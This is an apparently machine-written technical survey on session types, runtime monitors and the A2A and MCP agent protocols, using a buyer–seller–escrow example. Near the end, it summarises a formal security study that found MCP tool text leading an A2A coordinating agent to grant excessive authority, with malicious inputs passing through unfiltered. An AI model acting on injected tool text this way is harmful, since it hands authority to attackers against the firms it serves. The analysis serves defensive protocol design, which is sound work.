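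Barbanera and Hennicker allow loops between firms as long as each firm has only one interface role. With several firms, a gateway may have a choice of where to forward a message, so the firms write a connection policy. The policy has one machine per firm and describes which gateway passes which message to which other gateway, and when. It is itself a small communicating system that can be checked like any other.

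For the purchase with escrow, the original escrow protocol can serve as the policy. Each firm has one interface role that represents everything outside the firm. Under the policy, the buyer's "ask" goes to the seller's gateway and its "pay" goes to the escrow firm's gateway. Since the escrow protocol has already passed its checks, the three firms only have to check their internal systems.

The theorem states that if each firm's system and the policy are free of deadlock, the joined system is too, as long as no interface role has mixed states. The same holds for freedom from unspecified receptions and for progress, meaning that some role can take a step unless all have finished. Progress rules out the stranded warehouse agent, which the 2018 theorem did not. Freedom from orphan messages carries over even if interface roles have mixed states.

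These gateways can't copy a message to two firms or discard one that nobody needs. In Barbanera and Hennicker's example, four systems in a shopping mall react to customers, and two sensors have to report the same reaction because no gateway can duplicate the report. In 2024, Barbanera and Hennicker planned to add machines between the gateways to copy and discard messages. *Safe Composition of CFSM Systems via Partial Gateways* (Barbanera, 2026) cites their 2026 paper on "orchestrated" composition, in which a property again carries over if the connection policy has it.

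### Forwarding only some messages

The gateways described so far forward everything, so the role they replace cannot do any work of its own. Barbanera's partial gateways remove this limitation. In his example, a household robot cleans and humidifies the air, and its owner wants to control the humidity through a better external system. An ordinary gateway would replace the whole robot with a forwarder, whereas a partial gateway forwards only the humidity messages and lets the robot keep its other tasks.

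A firm can't freely choose which messages the gateway forwards. Suppose an agent may send either "a" or "b", and the firm has "a" come from outside while the agent still sends "b" itself. The agent may send "b" while "a" is already on its way, and "a" then stays in the queue as an orphan message. Barbanera therefore requires that wherever the agent can take a step of its own, it has no other step available. The agent can still choose between messages where the gateway forwards all of them.

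Under this restriction, the same properties carry over as in the theorem for several firms, provided the same conditions hold. Barbanera works out the details for two systems and expects them to extend to more systems. Lock freedom again does not carry over, because the earlier counterexamples still apply.

### Composing protocols without gateways

*Hybrid Multiparty Session Types* (Gheri and Yoshida, 2023) joins the descriptions of the systems without forwarders. A hybrid type describes one group's part of a larger protocol. It uses global-type notation for messages inside the group and local-type notation for messages that cross the group's border.

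Their example is a company with three departments, each with its own protocol designer. The director d tells the advertising team ad, the salesman s and the finance employee f₁ about a new product. A second finance employee, f₂, decides on a price or asks everyone to wait. With the data left out, the strategy department's hybrid type is:

```
d → ad: prod.  d!s; prod.  d!f₁; prod.
μX. f₁?d; { ok.   d → ad: go. end,
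            wait. d → ad: wait. X }
```

A chief designer writes one more global type, which contains only the messages between departments:

```
d → s: prod.  d → f₁: prod.
μX. f₁ → d: { ok.   f₁ → s: price. end,
              wait. f₁ → s: wait. X }
```

To check a department, one deletes the internal messages from its hybrid type and projects the chief designer's type onto the department's whole set of roles. The results must be equal. For the strategy department, both give:

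```
d!s; prod.  d!f₁; prod.  μX. f₁?d; { ok. end,  wait. X }
```

If every department passes, an algorithm combines the types into one ordinary global type for the company. Gheri and Yoshida prove that each role's projection from this global type equals its projection from its own department's hybrid type. Programmers can therefore work from their department's type alone, and no designer needs to see the complete protocol. The usual guarantees of deadlock freedom and liveness still apply to the whole company.

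This method suits departments of one company better than unrelated companies, because somebody has to write the shared type before the parts can be joined. The shared type also names every role that communicates across a boundary between parts. If the two trading firms used this method without changing who talks to whom, the shared type would show the approver as the sender of "accept" and "reject".

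### What the firms disclose and what they take on trust

The methods differ in how much a firm has to reveal:

| Method | What the firm discloses | What it can keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Gateways between two firms, with or without queues | The order of the messages that cross its border | All its internal roles and the messages between them |
| One global type for the joined system | The same for the guarantee alone, but its full global type to whoever computes the joint one | Nothing from that person |
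| Gateways between several firms | The order of the messages that cross its border, so that someone can write and check the connection policy | All its internal roles and the messages between them |
| Partial gateways | The order of the messages it has chosen to forward | Its internal roles and the agent's other messages |
| Hybrid types | The roles that deal with outsiders, and their messages to and from outsiders | Roles that deal only with colleagues, and all internal messages |

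In every case, the other firms also have to believe two of the theorems' assumptions, which they can't check from this information. The first is that the firm's internal system, together with its interface role, has the property in question. The second is that the firm's programs behave as their types specify.

If the sales agent's program waits for a deposit that the seller's global type does not mention, the joined system stops in the same place as before, even though H and K pass the comparison and the firms build correct gateways. A gateway gives some protection against unexpected messages. If the seller's side sends "counter", the buyer's gateway has no transition that accepts it, so the message never reaches B. But B then waits for an answer that the gateway will not deliver, and a gateway cannot supply a message that an agent failed to send.

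Hiding internal roles also makes it harder to know what evidence to ask for. When one global type lists all the roles, a seller can see that it depends on the escrow agent and ask for proof that this agent passed its check. A buyer's firm that sees only K does not know that the seller has a warehouse agent, so it does not know to ask for the same proof. If the warehouse agent never answers a lookup, the buyer's firm sees only that no offer arrives.

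## Monitoring agents whose code cannot be inspected

The guarantees so far depend on each agent conforming to its local type, which other firms can't check without the agent's code. A monitor gives them another kind of evidence without needing the code. It is a program between the agent and the network that compares each message with the protocol as it passes.

The simplest monitors come straight from projection. The monitor for a role stores that role's local type and its current position in it. For the seller in the escrow protocol, it works like this:

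```
position 1   ask may come in from B                         go to 2
position 2   offer may go out to B                          go to 3
             none may go out to B                           finish
position 3   accept may come in from B                      go to 4
             reject may come in from B                      finish
position 4   paid may come in from E                        finish
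```

If a message matches the current position, the monitor passes it on and moves to the next position. Monitor designers disagree about what should happen if a message doesn't match.

### Dropping wrong messages

A monitor can discard messages that violate the protocol. In *Monitoring Networks through Multiparty Session Types* (2013, extended in 2017), Bocchi, Chen and colleagues give every agent a trusted monitor that filters its incoming and outgoing messages. If the agent tries to send a message that its local type does not allow, the monitor discards it and stays at the same point in the protocol, while the agent continues as if it had sent the message. If a message that the type does not allow arrives, the monitor removes it from the queue and the agent keeps waiting. The work was partly for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, which manages data from a large network of ocean sensors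 and has to regulate third-party programs.

These monitors can also check data. In the paper's main example, a bank's server sends a cash machine the customer's balance, which must not be negative, and the machine may then withdraw at most that amount. If the server sends a balance of −100, its monitor drops the message.

A condition like this works only if the sender and the receiver have both seen every value it mentions. Bocchi and colleagues call a protocol monitorable if all its conditions meet this requirement. A type checker needs to examine only the sender's side, on the assumption that the other programs also passed. Monitoring can't rely on that assumption, so both ends must check. The escrow protocol would not be monitorable if the payment had to equal the price in the offer, because E never sees that price. If E relayed the offer to B, both would have seen the price that B received,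 and the condition would be monitorable.

Bocchi and colleagues prove two main results:

- Safety: an agent together with its monitor always satisfies its local type, whatever the agent's program does. If every agent has a monitor, the whole network satisfies the local types.
- Transparency: if an agent already satisfies its local type, adding the monitor doesn't change its visible behaviour.

Firms can therefore monitor some agents and type-check others. A further theorem, session fidelity, extends safety from the local types to the global type. Local checks alone can miss a message that was altered in transit. In the paper's example, one role sends a label with the number 10, but its partner receives a different label with the number 8. Both actions fit the local types, but no run of the global type contains them. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the network delivers messages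 unchanged.

Safety is weaker than it sounds. The definition of "satisfies" restricts only what an agent sends and how the agent treats a message it is ready to receive, so an agent that does nothing satisfies every local type.

The seller that makes counter-offers shows the effect. It sends "counter", which the agreed protocol does not contain, and its monitor drops the message:

```
                 program is waiting for        monitor is waiting for
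buyer            offer or none                 offer or none
seller           accept or reject              the seller to send offer or none
escrow agent     pay or cancel                 pay or cancel
```

The session has deadlocked, but the safety theorem holds because no wrong message reached any agent. Dropping a message works better when the message is superfluous. If a buyer adds a note after its order and the seller does not expect one, the monitor discards the note and both agents finish normally.

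### Black boxes and the login protocol

The theory of Bocchi and colleagues describes each agent as a program in a formal language, and it covers only protocols that have a classical projection. In *Monitoring Blackbox Implementations of Multiparty Session Protocols*, van den Heuvel, Pérez and Dobre (2023) remove both restrictions. They treat an agent as a black box, of which an observer sees only the sends, the receives and a signal that the agent has finished. They make three assumptions about it:

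- It never computes forever without a visible action.
- It is never ready to send and to receive at the same moment.
- It does nothing after signalling that it has finished.

An outsider can observe a breach of the third assumption, but not of the first two. The second assumption also rules out a common design in which an agent may send a reminder while it waits for a reply.

Their main example, adapted from Scalas and Yoshida, is a login protocol among a server, a client and an authorisation service, here called the authoriser:

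```
μt. server → client: { login. client → authoriser: pwd.
                              authoriser → server: succ. t,
                       quit.  end }
```

The server asks the client to log in, the client sends its password to the authoriser, and the authoriser tells the server whether the password was correct. The message "succ" carries this answer as true or false. The protocol then repeats until the server sends "quit".

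Classical projection rejects this protocol because nobody tells the authoriser when the other two have stopped. It rejects the escrow protocol without "cancel" for the same reason.

### Relative types

Van den Heuvel, Pérez and Dobre fill the gap automatically. Instead of local types, they use relative types, each of which describes the part of the protocol that concerns one pair of roles. To compute a relative type, an algorithm goes through the global type and treats each exchange as follows:

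- If the pair are the sender and the receiver, it keeps the exchange.
- If they are not, but the rest of their protocol is the same in every branch, it leaves the exchange out.
- If the branches differ and one of the pair took part in the exchange, that role must forward the chosen label to the other. The forwarded label is called a dependency message.
- If the branches differ and neither took part, the relative type is undefined.

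The login protocol has three pairs of roles:

```
server and client:       μt. server → client: { login. t,  quit. end }

client and authoriser:   μt. client forwards { login. client → authoriser: pwd. t,

quit.  end }

server and authoriser:   μt. server forwards { login. authoriser → server: succ. t,

quit.  end }
```

All three relative types exist, so the method accepts the protocol. It also accepts the escrow protocol without "cancel", because B and S can both tell E how their conversation went.

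The method rejects some protocols that full merge accepts. Suppose E also tells a carrier to ship after "pay" and to release the delivery slot after "cancel". Under full merge, the carrier accepts either message. But the relative type for E and the carrier is undefined, because it depends on the buyer's answer to the seller, and neither E nor the carrier takes part in that exchange.

### Building the monitors

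A second algorithm turns the global type into one monitor per role. It also goes through the protocol exchange by exchange:

- Where the role sends, the monitor waits for the agent to send one of the permitted labels, passes the message on, and forwards the label to every role that depends on it.
- Where the role receives, the monitor waits for a permitted message, delivers it to the agent, and forwards the label in the same way.
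- Where the role takes no part but depends on the outcome, the monitor waits for the forwarded label. If the role depends on both the sender and the receiver, the monitor waits for a label from each and signals an error if they differ.
- Where the role neither takes part nor depends on the outcome, the monitor does nothing.
- At the end, the monitor waits for the agent to finish.

The authoriser depends on both the server and the client, so its monitor is:

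```
repeat:
    take the label forwarded by the server, then the one forwarded by the client
    both are login:    let pwd in from the client, let succ out to the server, repeat
    both are quit:     wait for the authoriser to finish
    they differ:       signal an error
```

The monitor also passes the forwarded labels to the agent, which uses them to decide what to do next, but an existing agent may not understand them. Van den Heuvel and colleagues met this problem when they tested their toolkit, RelaMon, with a closed-source weather service, and they had to add a small translator program. A firm can therefore monitor an agent without seeing its code, but it may have to write a translator first.

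### A correct run and a faulty run

In a correct run, the client tries one password and then the server quits:

1. The server sends "login". Its monitor passes the message towards the client and forwards the label to the authoriser.
2. The client's monitor delivers "login" and also forwards the label to the authoriser.
3. The authoriser's monitor finds that the two labels match, and the authoriser gets ready for a password.
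4. The client sends its password to the authoriser, which sends "succ" to the server with the value false.
5. The server sends "quit". The server's and the client's monitors both forward this label to the authoriser, and all three agents finish.

Without the forwarded labels in the last step, the authoriser would keep waiting for another password.

Now suppose that the client has a bug and sends its password to the server:

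1. The first three steps go as before.
2. The client sends "pwd" to the server. Its monitor expects "pwd" to go to the authoriser, so it does not pass the message on.
3. An error signal takes the place of the client and its monitor.
4. The signal spreads to the server and the authoriser, and the session ends for all three.

The paper traces a different fault, in which the client's monitor accepts only "login" but its queue contains "quit", and the error then spreads to the server. Two firms could cause this by building their monitors from different versions of the protocol, even if both agents behave as their developers intended.

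### What the soundness theorem assumes

The paper's theorems depend on a definition of when a monitored black box satisfies its role. The black box must send only what its relative types allow, handle every message those types allow others to send, and forward labels that match the choices made. It must also make progress by acting when it is due to send a message and is not waiting for an earlier one, and by finishing once nothing remains to do.

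Soundness means that if every monitored black box satisfies its role, the network can always move from any state it reaches to one that matches a later stage of the global type. Such a network never produces an error signal. The session also can't deadlock, because at every stage the role due to send the next message can send it.

The transparency theorem shows that a black box that satisfies its role behaves the same with or without its monitor, if we ignore the forwarded labels and assume that only permitted messages arrive. The proof needs this assumption because the only way to find out which messages a black box accepts is to send it some.

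Bocchi and colleagues prove that every monitored agent satisfies its specification, however badly the agent behaves, but their definition counts a silent agent as well behaved. Van den Heuvel and colleagues exclude silent agents, but only by assuming that each agent makes progress. Installing the escrow agent's monitor does not give a seller's firm proof that the agent makes progress. That proof would require knowing how the agent responds to every permitted sequence of messages, and a monitor checks only the sequences that occur.

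When the assumption fails, the monitors still stop wrong messages and notify the other participants. But the soundness theorem no longer applies, and an agent that sends nothing triggers no error.

### Silent agents and slow agents

In *On the Monitorability of Session Types, in Theory and Practice (Extended Version)*, Bartolo Burlò, Francalanza and Scalas (2021) study monitors for two-party sessions in which sending and receiving happen as a single event. They call a monitor sound if it flags only programs that fail the type check, and complete if it flags every such program in at least one run. They prove that no session type except "end", which requires nothing, has a monitor that is both sound and complete, however it is designed.

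For a role that has to send, the proof compares two programs. One stops immediately, which violates the type, so a complete monitor must flag it in some run without having seen a message. The other follows the type but has not sent its message yet. The monitor has the same evidence about both programs, so it can also flag the second, which makes it unsound.

The proof for a role that has to receive uses a program with a missing branch, such as a seller that can handle "accept" but not "reject". As long as buyers accept, this seller behaves exactly like a correct one. When a buyer rejects, the monitor holds a message that the seller never takes, which looks the same as a correct seller being busy with something else.

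Bartolo Burlò and colleagues' monitors are sound and satisfy a weaker form of completeness. If a program fails the type check and has no unreachable code, then some run of it gets the session stuck. But the monitor flags the program only if it sends a wrong label or the wrong type of data. In the other cases, the program may be waiting for a message when it should send one, or may have stopped too early, and the monitor keeps waiting.

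Extra information helps with some of these cases. A monitor can catch an agent that stops too early if agents must signal when they finish, as the black boxes of van den Heuvel and colleagues do, and it can report a crash if it has a way to detect one. It still cannot distinguish a slow agent from one that is running but will never send its message. Adding a timeout would make the monitor unsound because it would also flag agents that are only slow.

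A lost message produces the same silence, but *Correctly Communicating Software* (van den Heuvel, 2024), the thesis that includes the black-box monitors, explicitly sets aside network reliability.

### Assigning blame

When a monitor detects a violation, the firms will want to know whose agent caused it. The two-party monitors blame the monitored program if it sends a wrong message, and its partner if a wrong message arrives from outside. Bartolo Burlò and colleagues prove that if a program passed the type check and the session halts before the program has finished, the monitor blames the partner.

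This result no longer holds once the protocol includes conditions on data. A seller that passed its type check may still offer a negative price, because the type requires only an integer. If the protocol also requires a positive price, the monitor will correctly blame the seller.

Blame is harder to assign with more than two roles. If the authoriser's monitor receives "login" from one side and "quit" from the other, it can detect that one label is wrong but not which one. In the paper's faulty login run, the error signal identifies both the client and the server, but not which of them is at fault. Van den Heuvel and colleagues did not design their monitors to assign blame, although they think more detailed error signals could do it.

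When an agent goes silent, the firms have no wrong message to blame on anyone, but the monitors' positions still show whose message is due. After the seller's "counter" disappears, the seller's monitor is waiting for the seller to send "offer" or "none", so the firms know where to look first, but they can't tell from the position whether the message is late or will never come.

### Dropping, halting and raising an error

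The monitors of Bartolo Burlò and colleagues halt at the first violation and stop forwarding messages in both directions. This protects the partner from anything else the faulty agent might send, but it also means that a mistake in the monitor can cut off a correct agent. In one of their examples, the protocol requires a client to send "Auth", but someone has written a monitor that expects "Login", so the monitor halts a correct client at its first message. Bartolo Burlò and colleagues therefore generate monitors automatically from the session type.

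Halting can leave other agents waiting, especially in a session with more than two roles. Suppose the buyer has paid, but the escrow agent sends the seller "refused" instead of "paid". If the monitor drops the message, the seller is left waiting. The seller also waits if the monitor halts without informing anyone, because it can't distinguish a halted monitor from a slow escrow agent.

An error signal is better for the seller, which learns that the session has failed. But the buyer has already paid and finished, and the protocol contains no message for returning the money. RelaMon leaves recovery to the agents, which may go back to an earlier state or start the protocol again. A restart would make the buyer pay twice unless its developer had planned for this case. An agent that ignores error signals will wait just as it would after a halt.

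Firms can reduce the damage by writing exits, such as a refund, into the protocol. *Practical interruptible conversations*, by Hu, Neykova and colleagues, extends Scribble, a language for writing multiparty protocols, so that a protocol can contain interrupts that arrive at any time. Their Python tools check these conversations as they run. Bocchi and colleagues use monitors that only drop messages, and they leave halting sessions and replacing wrong actions with valid ones for future work. Replacement carries a risk, since a monitor that turned "counter" into "none" would leave the seller still waiting for an answer.

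### What monitoring costs

Bartolo Burlò and colleagues measured how much their monitors slow down the response to a request. They repeated each test thirty times:

| Test | Increase in average response time |
|---|---|
| "Ping" and "pong" messages sent over HTTP | 13.8% |
| Email to a simple Python server that discards it | 34.0% |
| Email to Postfix, a widely used mail server | 6.7% |
| Ordinary HTTP requests | 4.8% |

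The Python server has the largest increase because it does almost no work before it replies, so the monitor accounts for more of the total time. An agent built around a language model usually takes much longer to answer than any of these servers, so the relative overhead should be smaller still. The figures leave out some of the overhead of a real deployment because the monitor ran in the same process as one of the two parties, which made forwarding fast. Tests with a separate process were slower.

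Dependency messages also add traffic. In the login protocol, each round has three ordinary messages and two forwarded labels. In the escrow protocol without "cancel", a completed sale needs five ordinary messages and four forwarded labels, two for the offer and two for the acceptance. If the designer restores "cancel" and uses monitors based on classical projection, a sale needs only the five ordinary messages. The relative types are therefore most useful when the firms can't change the protocol.

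### Who runs the monitor

The theorems assume trustworthy monitors but don't specify who should operate them. If the escrow firm runs the monitor for its own agent, the buyer and the seller have to trust that the monitor is correct and that all the agent's messages go through it. They need the same kind of trust when the firm merely announces that its agent passed a type check.

A firm can also protect itself by running a monitor at its own border. The seller's monitor can check every message that arrives from B and E without their cooperation, because the seller's local type lists them. It can't observe what B sends to E, so the first sign of a missing payment is that "paid" doesn't arrive, and even then the monitor can't distinguish a missing payment from a late one.

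The black-box monitors require more cooperation, since each may depend on labels that other firms' monitors forward. If the seller's firm tampers with its monitor to forward "none" to E after the seller has made an offer, the buyer's monitor still forwards "offer", so E's monitor detects the conflict and signals an error. This check fails if both firms' monitors forward the same false label. It is also unavailable if a role depends on only one participant in an exchange, in which case a single tampered monitor can send the role down the wrong branch.

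The firms could instead appoint a neutral operator to run all the monitors. The operator would then handle every message, including passwords and prices, and if a monitor crashed, the two agents connected through it would lose contact. Bartolo Burlò and colleagues consider a passive alternative, in which an agent reports each message to a monitor outside the connection. This avoids the delay and the risk of an outage, but a wrong message reaches the agent before the monitor can flag it, and the monitor must rely on the agent's reports.

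These arrangements cover only the messages that pass through a monitor or that an agent reports to it. If the buyer's agent can also email the seller's agent, the firms would have to restrict the agents' tools as well.

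## What A2A and MCP disclose about the agents they connect

Every check described so far starts from the order in which an agent sends and receives messages. Two well-known protocols for connecting AI agents provide other information instead. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent use tools and data sources.

Google released A2A in April 2025 and handed it over to the Linux Foundation two months later. According to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026, and more than 150 organisations support the protocol.

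### What a client learns from an Agent Card

An A2A exchange has two parties, a client that asks for work and a remote agent that does it. The A2A specification treats the remote agent as opaque, so the client has no access to its memory, tools or plans. The remote agent can pass part of the work to a third agent without telling the client.

The client gets an Agent Card, a file that the remote agent's developer publishes at a fixed address on the agent's web domain. The card gives the agent's name, version and network addresses, how to authenticate, and the optional features the agent supports. It also lists the agent's skills, each with an identifier, a name, a prose description and some tags. A skill may also include example requests and accepted data formats. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a technical reference, lists the same fields, none of which describes an order of messages.

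The client first sends a message, which can contain text, files, links or structured data. The remote agent either replies with a message, which completes the exchange, or opens a task. A task has an identifier and a state, and its results, such as a report or an image, are called artifacts.

### The states of a task

| State | What it means | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted, working | The remote agent has accepted the task or is working on it | The remote agent reports a new state, or the client tries to cancel |
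| Input required | The remote agent needs more information | The client sends it, or tries to cancel |
| Authentication required | The remote agent needs authorisation | Someone provides it, or the client tries to cancel |
| Completed, failed, canceled, rejected | The task is over | Nothing |

A ninth value, "unspecified", means the state is unknown. The specification defines the states but has no table of permitted moves between them. Its strictest rules concern the four final states. If a client sends a message to a finished task or tries to cancel it, the remote agent returns an error. A2A's *Life of a Task* explains that a client changes a finished result by starting a new task that refers to the old one.

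By default, the call that sends a message returns only when the task has finished or paused for input or authentication. One passage of the specification requires the call to return immediately, but the more detailed passage on this setting and Ghumare's guide both describe waiting as the default. This contradiction could cause an unspecified reception, because a remote agent written to return immediately might reply "working", which a client written for the default does not expect.

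A client that does not wait can follow the task in three ways. It can poll the remote agent for the task's current state from time to time. It can open a stream, on which events must arrive in the order the remote agent generated them. Or it can register a web address to which the remote agent sends notifications.

These methods do not fully provide the reliable channels that session types assume. A client that loses its connection may miss status messages, although it receives the task's current state when it reconnects. Notifications may arrive twice, and a remote agent may stop sending them after repeated failures. Remote agents are allowed but not required to use message identifiers to detect duplicates, so a client that repeats a purchase request after a broken connection could buy the item twice.

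### One task as a session type

Let C be the client and R the remote agent. With the default setting, a task follows this global type:

```
A  =  C → R: request.
      μt. R → C: { completed. end,
                   failed.    end,
                   canceled.  end,
                   rejected.  end,
                   input.     C → R: { more. t,  cancel. t } }
```

The type covers neither direct replies without a task nor pauses for authentication. After "cancel", R reports the task's state, which might not be "canceled" because the specification does not guarantee that a cancellation succeeds. The type treats a refusal as another "input".

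In an example from the specification that fits this type, a client asks a remote agent to book a flight. The agent pauses the task and asks where the user wants to fly from and to, which is "input". The client answers that the trip is from San Francisco to New York, which is "more". R then has the same five options as before.

Projection gives two local types:

```
client:         R ⊕ request.
                μt. R & { completed. end,  failed. end,  canceled. end,  rejected. end,
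                          input. R ⊕ { more. t,  cancel. t } }

remote agent:   C & request.
                μt. C ⊕ { completed. end,  failed. end,  canceled. end,  rejected. end,
                          input. C & { more. t,  cancel. t } }
```

The two types are dual, so a client and a remote agent that follow them cannot deadlock within a single task. The check also catches common mistakes, such as omitting a client's "input" branch on the assumption that tasks never pause. A remote agent that never pauses a task still passes, because subtyping lets it send fewer labels than its type allows.

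Cancelling a task while R is still working does not fit this type. C may send "cancel" at the same moment as R sends "completed", and the grammar of global types requires every choice to have a single sender. A2A handles the crossing by giving the cancellation request its own reply, which is either the task's new state or an error. With polling, the client always speaks first, and the grammar can express the choice:

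```
μt. C → R: { poll.    R → C: { working. t,    finished. end },
             cancel.  R → C: { canceled. end,  refused. t } }
```

Here "finished" stands for the four final states, and the type leaves out pauses. The session can't deadlock, but R may answer "working" forever.

### What the type cannot take from the specification

The A2A type is the same for every remote agent and every skill. A firm that tried to describe the purchase between the buyer and the seller in A2A's terms might get this:

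| Message in the purchase | Label in the A2A type |
|---|---|
| ask | request |
| offer | input |
| counter | input |
| accept | more |
| reject | more, or cancel |
| none | completed, failed or rejected, as the seller's developer prefers |

The seller that makes counter-offers deadlocked with the original buyer because the buyer could not handle "counter". In A2A, "offer" and "counter" both arrive as requests for input and differ only in their text, so both agents pass the duality check even though the buyer still cannot handle a counter-offer.

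A developer could put the real label in a structured part of each message, but the Agent Card lists only the formats the agent accepts, such as JSON, and not which labels a skill uses or in what order. The seller's developer could write in the card's description that a purchase needs a payment reference after the offer. A language model might interpret that correctly, but a type checker can't use it.

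*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 18 agent protocols and finds that most, including A2A and MCP, ensure that messages are well formed but not that both agents interpret them the same way. One of its examples is a request to book a flight to Springfield, which could mean the city in Illinois or the one in Massachusetts. A2A lets a remote agent pause the task to ask for input, but whether the agent notices the ambiguity and asks depends on how its developer built it.

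The specification also sets no limit on how long a task may last. It recommends a limit of 10 to 30 seconds for delivering a single notification, but a task has no field for a deadline. A remote agent can therefore keep a task in the "working" state for a month without breaking any rule about states.

### The order of messages in MCP

MCP connects a host, the application that runs an agent, to servers that offer tools, data and prompt templates. Inside the host, a component called a client handles the connection to each server. As *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) describes it, the MCP specification defines three phases: initialisation, operation and shutdown. A simplified type for an agent that calls tools is:

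```
host → server: start.   server → host: ready.
μt. host → server: { call. server → host: result. t,
                     stop. end }
```

This type fixes the phases but not the order of calls within the middle one. Suppose a warehouse server offers the tools "reserve" and "ship", and an item must be reserved before it can be shipped. Each tool has a schema that describes what it does and what data it takes. An agent can satisfy both schemas and still call "ship" first. The session's state stays in the host, so the host or the model it runs has to keep track of the order.

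*Formal Semantics for Agentic Tool Protocols* (Schlapbach, 2026) analyses this kind of gap with a process calculus, a mathematical notation for programs that interact by exchanging messages. The paper compares MCP with Schema-Guided Dialogue, a research framework in which a model learns to use unfamiliar services from written descriptions. It finds MCP incomplete and proposes a complete extension, MCP+.

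Schlapbach's companion paper, *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026), sets out five principles for writing schemas. One is to declare how tools relate, which would cover the rule that "reserve" comes before "ship". Others are to document how a tool can fail and to mark where it takes action. MCP standardises how a server and a host exchange schemas but leaves these matters open. Such declarations would help a host call one server's tools in the right order, but they would not show whether several interdependent agents can all finish.

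### Three correct tasks in a circle

Suppose the buyer B, the seller S and the escrow agent E communicate only through A2A tasks. Each is the client in one task and the remote agent in another, and each remote agent pauses its task to ask for one piece of information:

| Task | Client | Remote agent | What the remote agent asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell an item | B | S | The payment reference |
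| Collect the payment | S | E | The sale number |
| Make the payment | E | B | The account number |

Each question is reasonable, but B has no payment reference until it has paid, and it can't pay without an account number. E provides an account number only for a sale that already has a sale number, which S assigns only after it receives a payment reference.

Showing only the branches that matter here, the agents' local types are:

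```
B:  S ⊕ request. S & input.   E & request. E ⊕ input.
    E & more.    E ⊕ completed.   S ⊕ more.   S & completed.   end

S:  B & request. B ⊕ input.   E ⊕ request. E & input.
    B & more.    E ⊕ more.    E & completed.   B ⊕ completed.   end

E:  S & request. S ⊕ input.   B ⊕ request. B & input.
    S & more.    B ⊕ more.    B & completed.   S ⊕ completed.   end
```

The first six messages arrive without trouble:

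```
1.  B → S: request       2.  S → B: input
3.  S → E: request       4.  E → S: input
5.  E → B: request       6.  B → E: input
```

Now B waits for "more" from E, E waits for "more" from S, and S waits for "more" from B. All channels are empty, so the agents have deadlocked. Yet each pair has followed the A2A type exactly, and the two sides of each pair are dual if one looks only at the messages between them.

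The two-party guarantee doesn't apply here because it assumes that each program takes part in only one session, whereas every agent takes part in two tasks and makes one task wait for the other. A joint check of the three local types would find the deadlock in the seventh joint state. No global type projects to these local types, because after the sixth message no role is ready to send, so the global type would have no next exchange.

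The circle is hard to notice while the agents run. All three calls have returned normally, because a call returns when its task pauses, and all three tasks are in the legal state "input required". B can see its own tasks with S and E but not the task between S and E, so E appears to B to be slow in providing an account number.

Any client could break the circle by cancelling its task. If B cancelled the sale, S could cancel its task with E, and E could cancel its task with B. But the specification has no rule for when an agent should give up, and does not require an agent to pass a cancellation on to the other tasks that depend on the cancelled one.

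Agents that poll can get into a similar circle without deadlocking. If each waits for the next agent's result before finishing its own task, every poll returns "working" and no task ever finishes. A check for deadlocks would miss this because messages keep flowing, so the firms would have to check that every task can finish.

### A formal analysis of five agent protocols

Formal analysis of A2A has concentrated on security. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, examined A2A, MCP and three other agent protocols with a framework called AgentThread. It works in five steps:

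1. Researchers collect the specifications, data formats and software kits for each protocol.
2. Partly automated tools extract the individual rules and record whether each is a requirement, a recommendation or an option.
3. A compiler turns the rules into a model in TLA+, a language that describes a system as states and steps between them.
4. A model checker searches runs of up to 12 operations for a state that violates a security condition.
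5. Where possible, the framework replays the faulty run on real software.

The researchers applied 11 kinds of check to five protocols, which gives 55 combinations. Of these, 35 revealed a problem in the specification, 10 passed, and 10 did not apply or went unchecked. Tests on real software confirmed 12 of the 35 problems.

A2A passed the checks on message format and session lifecycle but failed the one on delegation. In the faulty run, one agent gives another a permission, and an attacker then passes on more permission than the second agent received. The A2A specification sets no limit on this, so Zheng and colleagues count it as a design gap rather than a rule violation. MCP's reference software more clearly broke a rule. The MCP specification requires servers to remove harmful content from tool outputs, but five malicious inputs passed through unchanged.

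Zheng and colleagues then built eight models that each connect two protocols, or two systems that use the same protocol. Thirty of the 43 security conditions across these connections failed, including seven of the nine for A2A with MCP. In one failure, text from an MCP tool causes an agent that coordinates A2A tasks to give another agent too much authority. No single record shows the whole chain of events. Neither protocol assigns responsibility for the program that joins them.

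These results show that faults can arise where two protocols meet even if each passes its own checks. Zheng and colleagues point out that the results don't show how common such faults are, because they chose the conditions to look for particular risks and used small models. Their tests also used version 0.3.25 of the A2A software kit. According to Ghumare, version 1.0 enforces rules on the order of streamed events that the earlier version did not.

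The study does not address the circle of three agents. Its conditions concern authority, consent, harmful content and records, not whether every task can finish. Zheng and colleagues also connected only two protocols at a time, because larger combinations would have taken much longer to search and made the cause of a failure harder to trace.

### What an Agent Card would have to carry

For a joint check, each card would need a local type covering all the agent's interactions in the session. A separate two-party type for each skill would not be enough, because the deadlock among B, S and E depends on the order of messages across tasks. B's type has to show that B waits for the account number from E before sending the payment reference to S. Today's Agent Card describes only what an agent does as a remote agent, so B's card would not cover sending the reference, which B does as a client.

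For firms to check their agents separately, each agent's card would need to specify a global type and its exact version, the agent's role in that type, and the projection the firms use. If firms connect whole systems through gateways, each firm could publish the type of its interface role, and the firms would check that these types are compatible.

A2A already has a place for such information. A card can list extensions, each with an identifier, a description and any number of parameters. An entry for the seller might contain:

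```
extension:      session types, version 1
required:       yes
skill:          sell an item
global type:    escrow purchase, version 3, with a hash of its text
role:           S
projection:     full merge
local type:     B & ask. B ⊕ { offer. B & { accept. E & paid. end,  reject. end },
                               none.  end }
```

The hash, a short code computed from the text, would let the firms confirm that they all have the same version. Messages would also have to carry labels such as "ask" and "offer" in a structured form that a monitor could read. And the agents would need a shared identifier for the session. A2A groups related tasks with a context identifier, but a remote agent may refuse one that a client proposes, so the three tasks in the circle may have no identifier in common.

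If a card marks an extension as required, the remote agent must reject clients that do not declare support for it. A firm that didn't want to publish its type to everyone could put it in an extended card, which A2A clients can fetch only after authenticating.

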